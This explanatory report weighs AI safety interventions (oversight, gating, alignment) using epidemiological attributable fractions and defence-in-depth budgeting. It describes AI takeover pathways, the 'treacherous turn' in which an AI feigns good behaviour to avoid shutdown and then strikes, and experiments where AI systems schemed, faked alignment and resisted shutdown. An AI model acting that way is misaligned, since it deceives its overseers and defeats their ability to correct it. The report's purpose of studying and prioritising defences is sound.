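# Choosing among AI safety interventions that each block most of the risk

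## Why several interventions can each block most of the risk

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field concerns catastrophes, in which AI systems, or people using them, kill a very large number of people or leave humanity with no real control over its future. Three kinds of intervention recur in proposals to reduce this risk. Oversight means watching what AI systems do and stopping or correcting them; people or other AI systems can do the watching. Deployment gating makes a model's release depend on tests, conditions or permission. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

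A funder, a government or a researcher planning a career might choose among the three interventions by estimating how much of the risk each would remove if it worked perfectly. These estimates tend to be large for all three, because most routes to catastrophe need several things to go wrong together. Suppose a company trains a model whose aims differ from what the company wanted, the tests before release miss the problem, and nobody notices what the model is doing until it is too late. Better training, better tests or closer monitoring would each have prevented that catastrophe, so it is counted three times, once in each intervention's estimate.

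Epidemiologists faced this problem when they tried to work out how much disease comes from smoking, diet or working conditions, and they developed most of the vocabulary for handling it.

### Sufficient causes and component causes

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced the relevant model of causation in 1976. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain it with a light switch. The light goes on only if the switch is flipped, the power lines are up, the wiring is sound, and the bulb works. Most people would say that flipping the switch makes the light go on, because the switch is usually the last of these things to change.

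A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce the outcome. If any one condition is removed, the rest are not enough to produce it. Each condition is called a component cause. Epidemiologists often draw a sufficient cause as a pie with the component causes as its slices, so the model is also known as causal pies.

The slices can act at different times. Rothman and Greenland describe someone who suffers a head injury that permanently disturbs their balance, and who many years later slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The head injury, the ice, the person's shoes and the missing handrail are all parts of the same sufficient cause.

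Most outcomes have several sufficient causes, and one component can belong to more than one. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020), in *Educational note*, give the example of heart attacks. In a younger woman, the set of causes may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man may have a heart attack with neither involved.

A component can therefore be worth removing even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the outcome. Many smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who have never smoked do, but eliminating smoking would still prevent the cases that depend on it, without anyone first having to identify the other components.

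### Attributable fractions and why they overlap

The usual measure of how much a component matters is its attributable fraction, the share of the risk that would disappear if the component were completely absent and nothing else changed:

attributable fraction = (risk − risk without the component) ÷ risk

*Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) illustrates the attributable fraction with an imaginary Ireland that is almost identical to the real one, except that nobody smokes. If the attributable fraction of smoking for heart failure is 12%, the imaginary Ireland has 12% fewer cases of heart failure.

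The arithmetic is simple with one cause but looks odd with two. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) count how many people in a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 would develop lung cancer over ten years, depending on whether they smoke and whether they work with asbestos.

| Lung cancer cases per 1,000 people | Asbestos | No asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 35 | 10 |
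| No smoking | 5 | 1 |

Of the 35 cases among people with both exposures, one would have occurred anyway from background causes. Asbestos alone accounts for 4 (the 5 cases in the bottom row minus the background case), and smoking alone accounts for 9. The other 21 required both exposures.

If these people had never smoked, there would have been 5 cases instead of 35, so the attributable fraction for smoking is 86% (30 out of 35). If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, there would have been 10 cases, so the fraction for asbestos is 71% (25 out of 35). (Pearce and Greenland's text prints 61%, but the figures in their table give 71%.) The two fractions add up to 157% because both include the 21 joint cases. Removing both exposures would prevent 34 of the 35 cases, or 97%.

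Measured rates show a similar pattern. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer risks from a 1986 study: 0.12% with neither asbestos exposure nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.51% with both. On those figures, removing smoking would prevent 85% of the cases among people with both exposures, and removing asbestos would prevent 79%.

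Such a sum has no upper limit, because a case can have any number of component causes and counts in full towards each. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s in which this point was overlooked. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had suggested that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and concluded that far less than 40% was left for occupational causes. The 40% figure may well have been too high, but the critics could not show that this way, because they treated each cancer as having a single cause.

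*Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) traces this persistent mistake through several influential works. The best known is a 1981 table by Richard Doll and Richard Peto, which the US government commissioned to help set priorities in cancer research. It attributed 30% of cancer deaths to tobacco, 35% to diet and 4% to occupation, with further entries bringing the total to 97%. Doll and Peto had warned readers not to add the figures, but readers added them anyway. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the listed figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

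Krieger's worry is partly about money. County Health Rankings, an American project meant to guide local health spending, then divided the causes of health into 40% social and economic factors, 30% behaviour, 20% clinical care and 10% physical environment. A reader of that list would naturally assume that dollars spent on different items compete to prevent a fixed amount of preventable illness.

The amount of overlap between the fractions varies, however. In simulated stroke data, Ferguson and O'Connell find attributable fractions of 11.3% for smoking and 26.9% for high blood pressure. Removing both would prevent 37.5% of strokes, slightly less than the 38.2% obtained by adding the two fractions. Overlap is a problem where many cases need both components, and whether they do has to be checked.

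An attributable fraction also depends on the setting, so it is a poor guide to a cause's general importance. Rothman and Greenland's example is yellow shanks, a trait that appears in fowl only if they have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one and call it genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn will attribute the same trait to diet. In general, the fraction for one cause rises when the causes it acts with become more common and falls when someone reduces them.

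How broadly a category is defined matters too. In 1960 a claim that 90% of cancer was environmental got a lot of publicity. Rothman and Greenland point out that if "environment" means everything other than genes, the right figure is 100% for cancer and every other disease, because every case involves something other than genes. Any category that is wide enough will have a large attributable fraction, and "oversight" may be such a category.

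### What is left after the first cause has gone

Suppose a health department has eliminated smoking from Pearce and Greenland's cohort and is considering whether to remove asbestos too. The 71% figure no longer applies, because only 5 cases remain. Removing asbestos would prevent 4 of them, or 11% of the original 35.

That 11% is a sequential attributable fraction. Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced the idea in 1995, and Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, restated it in explicitly causal terms. The numerator is the risk after removing some set of components, minus the risk after removing that set and one component more. The denominator is still the original risk:

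sequential fraction = (risk without the earlier components − risk without those and this one) ÷ original risk

If asbestos is removed first instead, the cohort drops from 35 cases to 10, and removing smoking then prevents 9 more, or 26% of the original 35. Both orders prevent 34 cases in total, 30 plus 4 with smoking removed first and 25 plus 9 with asbestos removed first. Ferguson and colleagues show that, for any number of components and any order of removal, the sequential fractions add up to the joint fraction, which is the share of risk that disappears when every component in the group is gone.

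The fraction of risk attributed to each factor can depend heavily on the order in which the factors are removed. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, analysed heart disease and seven risk factors among 2,217 Americans aged 40 or over. The seven individual fractions, each adjusted for the other factors, add up to about 203%, while the joint fraction is 92%. Smoking's sequential fraction was 21% when only diabetes had been removed before it, and 4% when five other factors had been.

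People sometimes want a single number for each cause that does not depend on the order of removal. Eide and Gefeller proposed the average attributable fraction, which is the mean of the cause's sequential fractions over every possible order.

| Share of the 35 cases prevented | Removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 86% | 26% | 56% |
| Asbestos | 71% | 11% | 41% |

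The averages add up to 97%, the joint fraction, and the remaining 3% is the background case. Luo and colleagues reach the same division by a different method. They study responsibility after the fact, such as how a court should apportion liability for a worker's cancer. Their rule gives a cause full responsibility if it alone made the difference, and splits responsibility equally if the two causes acted together or either would have been enough. Applied to Pearce and Greenland's cohort, their formula also gives 56% and 41%. With the 1986 rates, it gives 52% for smoking and 46% for asbestos.

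It is less clear whether averages should also guide prevention. Eide and Gefeller presented both measures as aids to choosing preventive strategies, and Rückinger and colleagues recommend the average as the most plausible estimate of a factor's impact on a population. The average divides credit among the factors, and the shares never add up to more than 100%. But the 41% for asbestos does not correspond to anything a health department could do. Removing asbestos prevents 71% of the cases if smoking is still common and 11% if smoking has gone. The average makes sense as a forecast for someone who has no idea which factor others will address first. Someone who knows what is already in place needs the sequential fraction, which answers the question Ferguson and O'Connell describe of which risk factor to target next after a successful campaign against smoking.

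Arguments over research funding also confuse assigning credit with deciding what to do. The "fair-share principle" for health research would fund work on each disease in line with the burden that statisticians attribute to it. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that these statistics assign each loss of health to a single cause. Causes are rarely independent of one another, so removing one would rarely reduce ill health by exactly its assigned share.

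Choosing between preventive strategies for a disease with several risk factors is an old problem. Walter (1980), in *Prevention for Multifactorial Diseases*, noted that planners often have to estimate the benefit of each strategy without knowing how the risk factors occur together in the population, and worked out when they can safely ignore the other factors. Removing one factor may also change another. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of diet, which affects blood pressure. A successful dietary programme prevents some strokes directly, and it also leaves fewer people with high blood pressure for the next programme to treat. AI safeguards plausibly interact in the same way. An alignment technique for training more honest models, for example, would also make oversight easier.

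### Cases that would have happened anyway

The causal-pie arithmetic above assumes that we know which cases needed both components, which population figures alone cannot establish. Pearce and Greenland give the example of a cohort of two people, both exposed to two hazards. In one version, either hazard alone would make the first person ill, while the second falls ill only from the combination. In another version, one person is vulnerable only to the first hazard and the other only to the second. In both versions, removing either hazard prevents half the cases, and removing both prevents all of them. Each hazard's attributable fraction is therefore 50% and the two add up to 100% in both versions, even though the hazards interact only in the first.

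The person whom either hazard would have made ill illustrates redundancy. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, define redundancy as acquiring all the components of two or more sufficient causes. Blocking one sufficient cause does not help that person, because another is already complete or soon will be. Redundancy lowers attributable fractions and can make a real cause look harmless.

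Timing produces a similar effect. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine 24 soldiers who develop leukaemia within 20 years of a nuclear test. Suppose that radiation brought every case forward by five years, and so contributed to all 24. Without the radiation, only the 6 men who fell ill in the last five years would have been free of leukaemia at the 20-year mark, so the attributable fraction in the usual sense is 25%. The measure counts only cases that would not otherwise have occurred within the period. A delay therefore counts in full if it moves a case past the end of the period, and otherwise not at all, however valuable the extra years may be.

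If two AI developers are each on course to lose control of a dangerous model within the same decade, a safeguard that stops only one of them at best postpones the catastrophe. Its attributable fraction over a ten-year horizon would be zero, although a few more years might give people time to fix the second problem.

### Four pathways to an AI catastrophe

Researchers have previously modelled AI catastrophe as the result of a combination of conditions. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back through the combinations of events that could produce it, and includes interventions that could avert the outcome. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) criticises a definition of catastrophe that covers only harm "directly caused by an AI model" for leaving out indirect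 and contributing causes. An epidemiologist would likewise see that definition as naming one cause of the harm and ignoring others that were also necessary.

In a causal pie for an AI catastrophe, some of the slices are failures of safeguards, such as "oversight fails" or "alignment fails." Removing one of these slices means having a safeguard that never fails. The following example has four pathways to catastrophe, each described by the conditions it needs. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

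| Pathway | Share of the risk | Alignment must fail | Gating must fail | Oversight must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model after release | 55% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A misaligned model used inside its developer | 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misuse of a released model | 15% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 10% | No | No | No |

A misaligned model is one whose aims differ from what its developers and users intend. If it causes harm after release, all three safeguards have failed: alignment training didn't give it the intended aims, release controls didn't keep it from being released, and oversight didn't stop it in operation. A developer may also use a model internally, to write code or run experiments, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Release controls don't apply to internal use, so only alignment and oversight can prevent harm there.

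Misuse is different because the model may be doing what its user wants, such as helping to build a weapon. Gating could keep that person from getting the model, and oversight could catch the attempt. In the last pathway, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that work as intended, until human choices have little influence. None of the three safeguards, as defined here, addresses this pathway.

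Adding up the pathways in each column gives the attributable fractions. Oversight appears in the first three pathways, so perfect oversight would remove 55 + 20 + 15 = 90% of the risk. Perfect alignment would remove 55 + 20 = 75%, and perfect gating would remove 55 + 15 = 70%. These fractions sum to 235%, but the joint fraction is 90% because none of the three interventions blocks the last pathway.

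Both fractions are correct, and more than half of the risk is counted in both because either intervention alone would block it. An advocate of alignment research who concluded from the 75% that gating can account for at most a quarter of the risk would repeat the critics' error about occupational cancer.

The sequential fractions are much lower. If oversight were already perfect, neither alignment nor gating would remove any further risk. If alignment were perfect, either oversight or gating could remove a further 15%, and the one added second would remove nothing more. If gating were perfect, either oversight or alignment would remove a further 20%. The average fractions, which split each pathway equally among the safeguards it involves, are about 36% for oversight, 28% for alignment and 26% for gating.

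The percentages in this example are invented, but oversight would rank highest whatever they were, because it appears in every pathway that any safeguard can block. Alignment ranks above gating only because the example gives a larger share to trouble inside the developer (20%) than to misuse (15%). If those two figures were swapped, gating would rank higher.

The fractions also depend on how each intervention is defined. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which could reasonably be called alignment. Under that definition, alignment would also block the misuse pathway, and its fraction would rise from 75% to 90%, the same as oversight's. Oversight's fraction is high partly because the term covers every way that people or machines might notice and stop a problem. A funder can only fund something narrower, such as a particular monitoring system at a particular company, and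 its attributable fraction would be much smaller.

The example also ignores redundancy by assigning each part of the risk to only one pathway. A company that fails to align one model is quite likely to fail with the next, so a world in which a released model goes wrong could well be one in which an unreleased model also goes wrong six months later. If such worlds are common, perfect gating would prevent less than 70% of catastrophes, because many would still happen through the developer's internal use.

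### From removing a cause to improving a safeguard

The comparison so far has been between safeguards that never fail, which no budget can buy. Ferguson and O'Connell warn that attributable fractions overstate what an intervention could achieve, partly because most risk factors are hard or impossible to eliminate, and partly because past exposure can leave lasting damage. For realistic programmes, they recommend the impact fraction, which is the share of the risk that disappears when a risk factor becomes less common. In their stroke data, a campaign that reduced physical inactivity by 20% would prevent about 6.7% of strokes.

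Similarly, suppose that in the four-pathway example extra work prevents one in ten of the oversight failures that would otherwise have occurred, spread evenly over the pathways. This removes a tenth of 90%, or 9% of the risk. A one-in-ten improvement in alignment removes 7.5%, and in gating 7%. These figures are closer together than one might expect from the debate over which safeguard matters most.

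The three improvements also hardly overlap. If the safeguards fail independently, making all three improvements removes about 21.6% of the risk, compared with 23.5% from simple addition. The 235% involves heavy double counting because it adds up the effects of perfecting each safeguard, and one perfect safeguard leaves little or no risk for the others to remove. While every safeguard still fails fairly often, most of the risk remains after one is improved, so improving the others is still useful.

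So the attributable fraction is useful for judging small improvements, because it gives the amount of risk that each proportional reduction in failures would remove. It doesn't measure how hard such a reduction is to achieve, and three further considerations bear on that.

Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort reduces the chance that a safeguard fails. A convenient unit for this is the halving, which cuts the probability of failure in half. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. It matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually make the easier gains, though a problem may also be neglected because nobody can see how to make progress on it. Cost includes the money and working time an intervention uses, and any burdens it places on others, such as a delayed release or a less capable model.

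Any of these can easily outweigh the differences between 90%, 75% and 70%. A million dollars might prevent 20% of gating failures or 10% of oversight failures. In the example, spending it on gating would then remove 14% of the risk, compared with 9% for oversight, even though oversight has the larger attributable fraction.

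## How to divide a budget among three defence layers

If several safeguards block the same pathway, perfecting any one of them would remove the whole risk, so attributable fractions can't show which one to fund. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, worked out how to divide a budget in this situation. The paper covers human extinction from any cause, and its examples include asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

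### Three layers and one product

Almost no harmful event could cause human extinction because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain, it would have to get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe, because some people live in isolated places or have years of stored food, and the survivors may be able to rebuild.

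Alignment research and deployment gating are both forms of prevention. Oversight is prevention when it stops a model before the model does damage, and response when the damage has already begun. None of the three contributes much to resilience.

The probability p that a given risk causes extinction by some date, such as 2100, is the product of three probabilities:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, the formula holds even if the layers tend to fail together. A weakness shared by several layers raises g or e.

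Suppose c = 0.5, g = 0.8 and e = 0.2, so p = 0.08. If any one of the three were zero, p would be zero, so each layer has an attributable fraction of 100%.

### Counting halvings

There are two obvious ways to measure an improvement in a layer.

| Layer | Chance that it fails | p after halving that chance | p after cutting it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention (c) | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| Response (g) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
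| Resilience (e) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Halving any factor halves the product, but the effect of cutting a factor by 0.1 depends on which factor it is, because 0.1 is a fifth of c, an eighth of g and half of e. Cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, so the value of the cut depends on how weak the other two layers are. Someone who hears only that a programme lowered a failure rate by ten percentage points therefore can't tell how much good it did.

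Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three probabilities "we can halve most often". Three halvings bring p from 0.08 to 0.01, whether all three are in resilience or there is one in each layer. A funder who wants the lowest p should buy as many halvings as the budget allows, in whichever layers they are cheapest.

### The allocation rule

The paper gives this advice in words, and a short derivation turns it into a rule for dividing money. Suppose a funder has a budget B and spends x on prevention, y on response and z on resilience, so that x + y + z = B. More spending on a layer lowers its chance of failure. Now consider moving a small sum from response to prevention. If the move lowers c by 0.3% and raises g by 0.2%, p falls by about 0.1%, and the funder should make it. Moves like this keep paying off until the last dollar buys the same proportional reduction in every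 layer:

−c′(x) ÷ c(x) = −g′(y) ÷ g(y) = −e′(z) ÷ e(z)

The term c′(x) is the change in c from one more dollar spent on prevention, and c′(x)/c(x) is the proportional change. A layer gets no money if its first dollar would reduce risk by less than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

The rule assumes that a funder can adjust spending a dollar at a time. The security economics paper *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) studies the same problem without that assumption. A computer user with a fixed budget chooses from a list of independent protections, each with its own price, to minimise the product of their failure probabilities. The user must buy each protection whole or not at all, so an excellent one that costs more than the whole budget is useless. A shutdown system that works only when every data centre has it might be useless to a funder for the same reason.

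### When to concentrate and when to spread

Whether the rule favours one layer or several depends on how quickly halvings become more expensive as the easy gains run out. In an essay on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many separate problems. He assumes that the problems range from very easy to very hard, with similar numbers at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that harder problems are no more valuable to solve than easy ones. Each tenfold step in difficulty then costs about ten times as much to clear as the one before, for roughly the same benefit. Each doubling of total spending therefore buys roughly the same amount of progress. He warns that the pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field.

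Suppose the three layers follow this law, with each doubling of total spending on a layer halving its chance of failure. Suppose others have already spent $40 million on prevention, $20 million on response and $10 million on resilience. The best way to divide new money then depends on how much there is.

| New budget | To prevention | To response | To resilience | Halvings bought | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
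| $10 million | 0 | 0 | $10 million | 1 | 0.04 |
| $50 million | 0 | $20 million | $30 million | 3 | 0.01 |
| $170 million | $40 million | $60 million | $70 million | 6 | 0.00125 |

The first $10 million should all go to resilience, where a halving is cheapest. Splitting it equally among the three layers would leave p at about 0.047 instead of 0.04. After that, total spending on resilience equals total spending on response, and the two should share the next $40 million. Prevention should get new money only once the budget passes $50 million. With $170 million, the funder should strengthen all three layers. Putting it all into resilience would leave p at 0.0044, about three and a half times the lowest achievable value.

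Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend significant investment in all three layers, but add that defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot in total. A small foundation may do better to pick one layer, especially if larger funders already cover the others.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models the total risk from AI and divides it into a part that spending can remove and a part that it can't. In the model, equal sums always cut the removable part by equal proportions. If whole layers worked like that, with no diminishing returns, the funder should spend even a very large budget entirely on the layer where halving the risk costs least.

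When spending can't remove part of a risk, further spending eventually cuts the total by smaller and smaller percentages. In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1%, and no amount of spending can remove half of it. Spending one year's GDP halves the other half, which cuts the total by 25%, to 0.75%. Spending another year's GDP cuts the total by 17%, to 0.625%, and no budget can bring it below 0.5%. These figures are assumptions, and Jones varies them widely, but any layer with some risk that spending can't remove will eventually stop being the best place for the next dollar.

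### The asteroid case

A layer can also be a poor investment from the start. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and hard to lower. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that nobody should put money into response here. Prevention and resilience are more promising, because astronomers can look for asteroids, engineers can learn to deflect them, and governments can secure food production against a long period of darkness and cold.

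Preventing asteroid strikes has a rough price. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) guesses that American planetary defence work has permanently halved the risk from devastating asteroids, and she generously estimates its cost at $3 billion. A planner with a similar figure for food production could compare the two directly. Chevalier stresses that the technology for reducing AI risk is much less developed and less clearly defined, so a price for halving that risk would be far more speculative.

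The paper uses asteroids to argue that, in general, a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. Whether that holds depends on why the probability is so high. Response to an asteroid fails because of physics, but a layer could also fail nearly every time because hardly anyone has worked on it, and then the first halving might be cheap. The value of g alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

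### Tractability, neglectedness and cost

If returns are logarithmic, the three considerations from the end of the previous section fit into one expression:

proportional cut from one more dollar = tractability ÷ (work already done × price of a unit of work)

Tractability here is the number of times that doubling the work on a layer would halve the risk that gets past it. Neglectedness matters because a small amount of existing work is easier to double. In the example above, the two layers were equally tractable, but prevention already had twice the spending of response, so an extra dollar for prevention achieved half as much. If doubling the work on prevention halved the risk twice instead of once, the two layers would be equally good investments.

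The expression closely resembles one that Cotton-Barratt derived in another essay for the value of research on a single problem. He multiplies tractability by the benefit of a solution and divides by the resources already spent. This matches the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, which many philanthropists use to compare causes. For layers on a single pathway, a halving has the same benefit at every layer, so importance drops out and the comparison depends on tractability and neglectedness.

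Neglectedness may often matter more than tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude among the problems people spend time analysing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses a scale on which neglectedness varies by six orders of magnitude. But *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a critique of quick estimates made with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, points out that some approaches can solve only a fraction of a problem however much money they receive. Its example is technical alignment research, which its author doubts could reduce to near zero the risk that rogue AI agents make the Earth uninhabitable.

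A comparison of measures has to count the harm each one does when used, as well as the money spent on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out plans for containing AI systems that have escaped human control. In the most severe incidents, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage. The money spent writing such a plan might be small compared with the damage from carrying it out. If officials would hesitate to carry it out, the plan also lowers g by less than it appears to.

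### Where AI fits

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each risk by how it gets through the three layers. In their AI scenario, unforeseen rapid learning produces an agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. They class the risk's origin as "unseen", meaning a fairly small group triggers it without knowing the danger. The risk then grows by "leverage", in a few very large steps, though they add that it could instead cascade rapidly through many smaller ones. They class the last stage as an "agency" risk, in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach every survivor.

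These labels give some indication of how expensive a halving is likely to be. It is hard to design a specific safeguard against a danger nobody has noticed, so the paper recommends general measures such as regular searches for new risks. Leverage leaves few chances to respond, but blocking even one step would achieve a lot. Resilience is harder to build against an agent that can anticipate and counter survival plans. The paper doesn't estimate c, g or e for AI, so the labels alone aren't enough to decide how to divide a budget.

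The "unseen" label now looks out of date. The paper's reason for using it was that nobody knew of machine learning methods that could produce such behaviour. Gruetzemacher cites later experiments in which AI systems schemed, pretended to be aligned and resisted shutdown. Such a catastrophe would now be closer to what the paper calls an "accident", an unintended event that people knew was possible. The paper recommends guarding against accidents with failsafe systems, strict operating routines and sometimes giving up the technology. These measures are easier to specify and fund than a search for unknown dangers.

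Several authors argue that response and resilience are the neglected layers for AI. The grant-making charity Founders Pledge says in *Building global resilience to AI risks* that prevention receives a large share of the money and attention, and that resilience is probably also more tractable. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same emphasis on prevention in AI companies' safety policies and suggests that it arises because everyone benefits from being ready for a crisis, while the costs fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity. If that is the main reason for the neglect, cheap halvings may well remain, unlike in the asteroid case. None of these authors estimates what a halving would cost.

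Estimates of how neglected each layer is also depend on how the layers are defined. Founders Pledge lists shutdown mechanisms under resilience, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would count them as response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "resilience" more broadly, and includes measures that make a shock less likely. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns against combining a broad definition of a problem's importance with a narrow count of the existing work. Someone who credits AI resilience with the benefits of vaccine stockpiles and secure power grids must also count what governments already spend on them. New funding also affects how neglected a layer is. The OpenAI Foundation, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, expects to put significant resources into cybersecurity for organisations that can't easily afford it.

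### Interactions and other pathways

The allocation rule assumes that spending on one layer leaves the others unchanged, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't considered interactions. For example, they say traffic restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment but make a malicious attack harder. Gruetzemacher describes a helpful interaction, in which secure supplies of food and medicine make officials more willing to order a drastic shutdown. Spending on those supplies lowers both g and e, so a funder should count the halvings in both.

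Interactions can also make it best to spend the whole budget on one layer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attacks on the financial system and derives a threshold for the attacker's capability above which the defender should spend everything on prevention and nothing on detection. The threshold is lower when detection adds more to extreme losses in the model.

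Some conditions weaken every layer at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention regional wars, which can damage the international cooperation that many defences need. A measure that lowered c, g and e by 10% each would cut p by 27%, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether such measures do more good than work on particular risks.

The rule also accounts only for extinction. In the example with p = 0.08, the chance of a catastrophe is 50% and the chance of a global catastrophe is 40%. Halving c halves both figures, but halving e changes neither. Anyone who also wants to avoid disasters short of extinction therefore has reason to spend more on prevention, and somewhat more on response, than they would under the rule.

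Some pathways to a permanently bad future don't pass through the three stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates pathways that begin with a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence described in the earlier four-pathway example. Gradual disempowerment may involve no single event for a response team to contain. For this pathway, the paper considers whether people can preserve or restore meaningful control as they depend more on AI.

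Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say how to divide money between different risks either, though they suggest giving each risk its own c, g and e. Each AI pathway also needs its own values, because the product gives the risk from one pathway and the total risk is the sum over several. Suppose that a second, separate pathway adds 0.02 to the 0.08 in the example, and that a new prevention measure halves c on the first pathway only. The total falls from 0.10 to 0.06, a cut of 40%. A resilience measure that halved e on both pathways would instead lower it to 0.05.

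## Choosing when experts disagree about the risk

The allocation rule requires a probability of failure for each layer. Because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate those probabilities from, they have to come from experts, who disagree widely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some experts think it implausible that humans will lose control of AI within the next several years, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

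A funder may not have to settle that dispute before choosing what to fund, because the best choice is sometimes the same whichever expert is right. A small model from 2017 is enough to show when this happens.

### Six conditions for catastrophe

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, built the fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* and named it ASI-PATH. It covers one kind of catastrophe. Humans build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware, and the improvements compound until it is far more intelligent than people. This artificial superintelligence then gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

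1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so nothing keeps the AI from gaining that power.
4. Humans fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

An epidemiologist would call this a single sufficient cause with six components, each with an attributable fraction of 100%. Alignment research works on the fourth condition. Containment includes much of what this report calls oversight, along with limits on how far an AI can improve itself. The model also includes review boards, which resemble deployment gating but could stop risky projects before there is an AI to deploy.

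Barrett and Baum left numbers out of the tree because they thought many of the values were too uncertain. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added some to compare two experts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had set out the case for worrying, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had published replies to it.

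### What Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice an AI with bad values in time to contain it. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it knows humans would otherwise correct it or shut it down, then strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks a web of lies would be too complicated for an AI that is still less capable than humans. He expects it to show its bad values before it learns to hide them, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble".

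The two also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is much easier to build in than anything resembling human values. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts. But AI systems keep getting better at learning complicated things, so he doesn't think the task is extraordinarily difficult.

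Finally, experts disagree about whether an AI that starts with bad values would improve them. Bostrom expects it to protect its current goals, because its future self would be less likely to achieve them if its goals changed. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, though he concedes that these could be abstract enough to include things people would find abhorrent.

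Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability. They assumed the other three conditions were certain to hold, so the total is the product of the three rows.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Authors' weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI fails to correct its own goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
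| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The last column reflects how convincing the authors found each argument. They gave Bostrom's view a weight of 10% on containment, 30% on giving the AI safe goals and 90% on whether it would correct itself.

Baum and colleagues estimated these numbers from the two experts' writings, and neither expert supplied them. They say they put little effort into the estimates, which are mainly for illustration, and that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They add that 0.25 is probably too high, because it is not certain that anyone will build a seed AI, and that both experts could be wrong.

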